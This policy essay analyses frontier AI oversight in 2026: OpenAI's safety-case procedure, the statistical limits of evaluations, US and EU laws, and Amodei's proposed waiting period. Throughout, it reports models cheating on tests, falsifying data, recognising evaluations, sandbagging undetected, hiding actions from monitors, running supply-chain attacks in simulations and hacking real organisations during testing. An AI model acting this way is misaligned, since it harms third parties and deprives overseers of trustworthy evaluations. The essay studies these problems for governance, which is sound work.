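On 28 September, while the company's most capable models were still on hold, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this standard an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

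The documents would have to show how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors for problems. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should, for example, remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

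卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The team in charge of the run writes the safety case.
2. Somebody from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the first team must reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
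5. If somebody finds a new problem that may invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

The veto makes this stricter than a majority vote, and whoever writes the dissenting report has to look for faults that the team might prefer to miss. An ignored alert would also trigger a pause automatically, without anyone having to decide. But the veto holders are executives of a company that wants to finish its models. OpenAI proposed to make safety part of the performance reviews of the leaders in charge of a run, which might counter some of that pressure. The board's safety committee and auditors would have access to the case, but neither has a veto.

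Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred standards "that a model needs to pass before training" to a pause with an end date. The 2026 proposal is a more workable version of that idea. It places the check after pretraining, when reviewers have a model to examine, and before or during the reinforcement learning that makes the model a more capable agent. Unlike Anthropic's delay of late 2026, the proposal doesn't restrict pretraining, and The Indian Express notes that it doesn't cover deployment either.

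In another respect, OpenAI now holds itself to a weaker standard than Altman proposed then. He wanted a government agency to license developers and outside experts to judge whether a model had passed. Under the guidelines, OpenAI's own leaders decide. The company was still implementing the guidelines in late September, and by 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases. Mowshowitz was unsure that the proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

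### The case against self-judged thresholds

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, OpenAI's thresholds have a problem that better wording can't fix, because the people who apply them work in that culture.

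Outsiders also have trouble checking OpenAI's repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the groups reported the weaknesses.

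OpenAI largely concedes the general criticism. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks. He called for mandatory national regulation based on capability, with common tests, independent assessment, incident reports and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He did not ask for the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023. He also wrote that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk, as its framework requires.

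In November, OpenAI also expanded external evaluation by signing agreements that give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to unfinished models, training data, monitoring systems and staff. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. This access should make it much harder for OpenAI to misdescribe a test result. But ITPro does not report that any evaluator can stop a run, so OpenAI could still continue one after a critical report.

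OpenAI's best defence is that it declared Astra Critical and halted its training in September, though no law forced it to do either, and that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before the planned release. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had accepted a competitive disadvantage by halting training in September, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

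That record is evidence that a company can stop itself for days or weeks. It is weaker evidence that a threshold can block a release, because OpenAI declared Astra Critical when it already had safeguards it considered good enough to release the model. OpenAI has not yet had to decide in public whether to make such a declaration when the safeguards were a year away and a rival was about to release a similar model. Its incentive to avoid the declaration would be much stronger in that case.

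## What safety tests can show before a release

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds depend on measurements of their models, and a government licence would too. Four careful measurements from 2026 show how much a regulator could have learned before deciding whether to allow a release.

### Three estimates for one model

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can manage. Its "50% time horizon" is the time people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate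 then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats may be unable to do the task, but it may also have taken a shortcut on a task it could have done honestly, and finding the shortcut itself takes skill.

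If a regulator had set a limit of 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under the first rule and failed under the other two. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable evidence about an ordinary new model, but the trend is least useful when a model jumps well ahead of it, which is also when a gate is needed most.

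The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the same problem. It looked for cheating in its hacking exercises and found attempts by every model it examined. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models, when asked, called their own cheating wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, which takes time.

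### Novices in a biology laboratory

Whether a model helps people make biological weapons depends on what they can do in a laboratory, which a written test can't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of laboratory work. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without their misuse filters, while the other had only the internet.

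Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Because so few people in either group succeeded, this is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

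They then pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate. Among people with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner.

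A regulator could have concluded that these models probably did not make a typical novice several times more likely to succeed, but the typical novice may be the wrong person to study. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker might learn to get much more out of the same model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

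### Attacks in a simulation

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI used difficult hacking exercises to test whether the model would attack targets outside them. Earlier attempts at the exercises had failed, and the simulated internet access looked as if someone had left it on by accident. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs with its cyber filters off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers.

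AISI published those figures on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. On the day of release, a regulator would have had the lower figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, and 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Neither source explains the difference between 12 percent and 29.2 percent, and the two figures may measure different things.

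Even so, this is the clearest finding of the four. Without its filters, Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task, and did so more often than its predecessors. It is much harder to say how often it would attack real systems. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. The result is less alarming if it attacked only because it had recognized that the targets were fake. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

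In OpenAI's own test of the same danger, Astra had made no such attacks. A regulator who saw only that test would have thought the model stayed within its limits. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

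But Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested. This happened in 50.6 percent of samples at the maximum reasoning setting and in 41.1 percent at a high setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Some experimental evidence suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though a model that recognises one may still behave as it would elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

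*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of other episodes. This is only a correlation, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model suspected a test and reasoned that refusing might be correct, but then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 open models, argues that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

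Models can recognise some tests more easily than others. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure this, which a regulator could use to drop the tests that models recognise most easily. The method still has to work on models that may not write down everything they notice. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to, Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors catching it. Nobody has shown that Astra does this unprompted. But a capability gate allows the release of models with low scores, so a model that deliberately underperformed would pass.

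### How much danger a clean result allows

Suppose evaluators run a test *n* times and see no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 clean runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures.

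| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. How much the difference matters depends on the harm. A model that made ten thousand false statements in a million answers would be a mediocre product, but one successful biological attack would be a catastrophe. Evaluators would need about three million runs without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses, which is impractical when a single run can take hours.

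The bound also applies only to the kind of use the evaluators tested. Apollo did get 20,000 clean runs from Astra when the research task's instructions explained the harm false data would do. Without that explanation, Astra produced the 17 failures in 10,000 runs, equivalent to 1,700 in a million, so users who left it out would see far more failures than the bound of 150.

The result is weaker still if the model can tell when it is being tested. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, it fails in only *p*(1 − *q*) of the runs, and the bound rises to 3/[*n*(1 − *q*)]. When *q* is 0.5, about the rate at which Astra voiced its awareness at the maximum setting, 300 clean runs allow a failure rate of up to 2 percent. When *q* is 0.9, they allow up to 10 percent. If the model recognises every test, clean runs provide no evidence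 of how it behaves in real use.

More realistic tests reduce this problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had previously given to AI models and had Astra produce the next step in each. Its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, or about 630 per million, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. This makes the misbehaviour rate more believable, but it comes from tasks set by OpenAI's own staff, and a criminal would ask for different things.

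### Slow tests and fast models

Hong and colleagues' trial began on 26 June 2025, and they published the results on 18 February 2026. Two new models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out while participants were still working in the laboratory, and by the time of publication Anthropic was already assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Requiring such a trial for every new model would have delayed each release by almost eight months, longer than the pause that the 2023 letter proposed. A regulator that relied on the published trial instead would have judged new models by how older ones performed.

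Tests can also quickly become too easy. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also broke in every time it completed a run. AISI announced this on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

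The Zero Energy result may overstate or understate the danger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three reasons it may be an overstatement: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was fighting back, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI also believes the models can do more than it measured, since better software around them, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

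Evaluators often have only a few days to finish their tests before a release, as Apollo did. AISI warns that as developers release models faster, outside evaluators may not have time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

Tests have also caused harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, also during testing. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters disabled, took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In a separate case, a model given an exercise that was accidentally impossible ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set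 off a security alert.

AISI responded by building internet access controls and real-time monitoring to block dangerous agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Such precautions are clearly needed, but they can make a test less convincing. Cutting a model off from the real internet limits the damage it can do, but also gives it more chances to detect that its surroundings are fake. A rule that requires more testing before release also means more runs in which something can go wrong, so the developer needs safeguards for the tests as well as for the release.

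### Ways to manage with weak tests

Developers can allow for measurement error by setting the threshold well below the point of danger, as Anthropic did with a sixfold buffer that it later dropped. The buffer must be larger than the error, and METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times its lowest.

A safety case can combine test results with other evidence. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber abilities. A developer could hardly make that argument for a model that breaks into Zero Energy, and would have to rely on safeguards such as filters and customer vetting. Several safeguards together can achieve a failure rate too low for any single test to prove. If a model fails in 1 percent of uses and a separate filter blocks 99 percent of the failures, a failure gets through in only 1 in 10,000 uses. This assumes that the filter works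 equally well on every failure, but an attacker will look for the ones it misses.

Outside evaluators reduce the conflict of interest but still depend on the developer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR also argues that testing a finished model can't settle some questions, such as whether training has made the model safer or only better at evading monitors. To answer that, evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems, which OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 may provide.

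Developers can also keep testing after release. If the first 10,000 real uses produce no serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failures in similar uses falls to 0.03 percent. A staged release collects this evidence from real use while few people are exposed. OpenAI now monitors all of its customers' use of Astra with tools for signs that the model is misbehaving. Part of that monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct. If this trend continues in later models, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

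METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and so would probably notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra did misbehave less in most of OpenAI's tests. It may well be safer, but a regulator can't easily write a rule for results that could mean either that a model is safer or that it is better at avoiding detection.

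### Who has to prove what

When a test leaves a wide range of possible values, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under a lenient gate, the regulator must show that the model is too dangerous, so it may hold the model back only if the whole range lies above the limit. A strict gate requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, which means the whole range must lie below the limit before release. The limits in this table are invented.

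| Measurement | Estimate and 95% interval | Invented limit | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, with cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 24 hours | Release | Hold |
| Effect of mid-2025 models on a novice's chance of success | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 2 times | Release | Hold |
| Failure rate after 300 clean runs | 0% (0 to 1) | 0.1% | Release | Hold |
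| Astra's attacks outside its task, 60 of 499 runs | 12% (about 9 to 15) | 1% | Hold | Hold |

Only the last result is strong enough to lead to the same answer under both rules, but it comes from a simulation with the filters off, and OpenAI released Astra with them on.

The burden of proof also affects how good the tests will be. A small, noisy trial produces a wide uncertainty interval, which can leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. If a strict gate blocks release until tests rule out danger, the developer has a reason to pay for larger trials and give evaluators more time. The developer benefits from inconclusive results under a lenient gate, which allows release unless tests demonstrate danger.

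OpenAI accepted the burden of proof for Astra, as Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4, by acting on a danger that it could not rule out. Both companies could still release their models by adding safeguards. If that were not an option, a strict gate could become a ban, because nobody can run enough tests to prove that a very rare disaster won't happen. But somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and tests of safeguards have the same statistical limits as tests of models.

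A timed pause avoids all these disputes while it lasts, and it helps most where evaluators lack time. Apollo could have done more in three months than in three days, and Hong and colleagues could have recruited more people. More time helps much less with models that recognise tests, unless researchers use it to find a better method. Keeping the laboratory trial up to date would have required a general pause on training, because if only one company had paused its release, others would have continued to bring out stronger models.

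If a developer can notice and correct a danger, such as false reports of finished work, a staged release with monitoring is probably enough, and a strict gate would hold back useful models for little benefit. If the first failure could kill thousands of people, weak tests are a better argument for a strict gate than for a timed pause, because a pause ends even if the danger remains. A regulator could combine the two by guaranteeing outside evaluators a minimum period with each finished model, then keeping the burden of proof on the developer after that period ends.

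## Laws on release and the proposed waiting period

The frontier-AI laws of California and New York don't let regulators require a minimum testing period or make a developer prove that a model is safe before selling it. Both laws mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026, it has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that US regulators should be able to halt training and internal use as well, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors.

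### What the American laws require

California came closest to a capability gate in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it internally, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer would have judged that risk itself, without needing a permit from an agency, and the state's attorney general could have sued the developer for judging it badly.

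Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost and could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. Brad Smith had described the same gap to the Senate a year earlier.

In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the compute threshold, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. These duties do not prevent a company from releasing a model that it has itself reported to be dangerous.

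SB 53 gives a company's own gate some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. But the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy. Keeping the two separate lets a company promise less in the framework the state enforces than in the policy it advertises.

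New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers would have to register from November 2026.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit is a stronger check than a company's report on itself, but an audit that finds a fault does not by itself stop a release.

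The only federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

### The European power to restrict a model

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

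The Commission can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Under the act, these measures are requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

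The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is closer to Marcus's proposed recall power than to a licence. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Commission has to notice a problem and act. The power also covers only a model's availability on the market, so it doesn't address dangers during training or internal use.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | Main duty | When it applies | Maximum penalty | Can it stop a release? |
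|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Before training, then before use or release | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for later violations | It could have, through the courts |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Published framework and model reports; incident reports, usually within 15 days | By the time of deployment | $1 million per violation | No |
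| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to carry systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Yes, in the EU market |
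| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, external auditor, board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | No |

### Amodei's case for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

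That is an answer to Altman's question of 2023 about what developers would do when a pause ran out. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei had four uses for the time:

- better day-to-day operations, such as monitoring and sandboxes;
- alignment research;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- better tests.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about the pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

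Amodei proposed that each frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish unfavourable findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

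The second step needs government help, because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. For the third step, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

### The five principles of November

In Part 2 of the essay, Amodei brought the speed limit into a proposal for domestic law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

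1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security when it starts to train a new frontier model and when it starts to use one internally, as well as before release. It would also report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.
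3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders the access that Anthropic had promised.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models.
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds. If a model crossed one without a matching improvement in safety, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

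The second and fifth principles both include a power to halt a model. Under the second, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. The regulator would seemingly have to show that the risk is unacceptable, as in a lenient gate. Under the fifth, the developer would have to meet a standard set in advance, so the burden of proof would be largely on the developer. Amodei preferred the thresholds to caps on computing power but proposed no values for them.

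Either power would go beyond the Commission's, because it would cover models that never go on sale. It would also go beyond the deployment licence Smith supported in 2023. An American agency with such a power in July 2026 could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, if it had known about the danger.

Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed every rule. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz agreed on all three points but doubted that the tests and audits would be able to constrain companies. He also reported that the laboratories, worried about their intellectual property, had not given embedded evaluators the full access they had promised.

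### What the wait covers

The waiting period would bar a developer only from using a new model to make future frontier models more capable. It would cover the model's first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would be exempt, so the developer's researchers could immediately test the new model or use it to improve security or study alignment.

During the waiting period, the developer's staff could still train the next model with the help of older models whose waiting periods had ended. The wait also doesn't by itself keep the new model from customers; the other principles address customer access. A law would therefore have to cover rival developers that buy access to the model. Otherwise, they could use it for their own research before its maker could.

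Anthropic's trial version of the waiting period lasts 14 days from the end of training and applies to each model that advances the frontier. A law would need a more exact starting point, because developers save many versions of a model during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. Changing the weights would change the hash, so a developer couldn't start the waiting period with one version and then deploy a later one.

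This design is stricter than Amodei's because it would bar all internal use beyond safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. It would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a developer could not avoid it by improving its models in small steps. In an emergency, such as the need to counter a harmful model, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early.

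annawang decided against blocking the training of the next checkpoint, because developers would respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing and because the delay would create a small overhang.

### Why add a period to a gate

Amodei's September essay had already suggested a gate, under which a model reaching a capability threshold should need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. But a gate doesn't limit how quickly models follow one another. If each model passed its tests in three days and then helped to build a better one in a month, people would soon have very little time to understand any of them.

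The proposed waiting period would set a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to improve its successors. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that the wait would also keep people involved in development and give them time for longer tests and better security.

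A fixed waiting period also gives evaluators the time that Apollo lacked with Astra. The developer gains nothing by hurrying them, because it can't use the model for capability research any sooner. Some problems, as annawang points out, appear only when many agents work together or a task runs for a long time, so a short test is likely to miss them even if the testers are honest.

The proposed waiting period would be a mixed rule because an agency could extend it, but it would end if the agency did nothing. Under a stricter version, the model could not be used in capability research until the agency approved it.

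### A 75-day wait with four models a year

Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 91 days, or about four a year. Without a wait, each model can help build its successor for the whole 91 days. With a 75-day wait, halfway between Amodei's two figures, the developer must use the previous model until day 75 and can use the newest for only the last 16 days. A 60-day wait would leave 31 days, and a 90-day wait would leave one.

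How much this slows the developer down depends on how much worse the previous model is as a research assistant. Let *s* be the speed of research with the previous model, as a fraction of the speed with the newest. Over the 75 days, the developer gets through 75*s* days' worth of work and does the remaining 91 − 75*s* at full speed. One generation then takes

75 + (91 − 75*s*) = 91 + 75(1 − *s*) days.

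| Research speed with the previous model | Days per generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 98.5 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 106 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 128.5 | 2.8 |
| 0% | 166 | 2.2 |

The bottom row assumes that development stops completely during the wait. If successive models are similar, the rows near the top are more realistic, and the developer would probably still finish more than three generations a year.

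The same wait matters more as the cycle gets shorter. A developer that built one model a year could use its newest model for 290 of the 365 days, about 79 percent of the cycle, compared with 18 percent in the example. If AI assistance cut the cycle to 60 days, the developer would finish each successor before the newest model's wait ended, and could never use a model to help build the one directly after it. This explains the comparison with a control rod, since the wait has little effect while progress is slow and constrains development more when AI begins to speed up its own development.

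Safety researchers would have the newest model from the first day, which would give them a 75-day head start in every generation. The benefit depends on who decides what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides this for itself under its 14-day rule. Better monitoring of long tasks, for instance, makes agents safer, but staff may also learn from it how to make agents more capable.

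Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each generation of AI. Lifland's estimate of about two weeks' delay from Anthropic's rule was for an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research.

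They conclude that Amodei's proposal would not provide the extra year or two he wanted. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, a 75-day wait would produce a delay of a little over five months, and a full year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days. These figures come from one speculative model, so the ratio is more useful than the exact number of days.

### A limit relative to people

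Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. It argues for a capability gate, under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. It also argues for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".

Unlike the gate, the limit could rule out building a model that would pass every alignment test. Altman and Brockman reason that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if it is perfectly aligned. The limit has no end date. It would rise as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable, so its exit condition depends partly on progress outside the model.

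They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the actual tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

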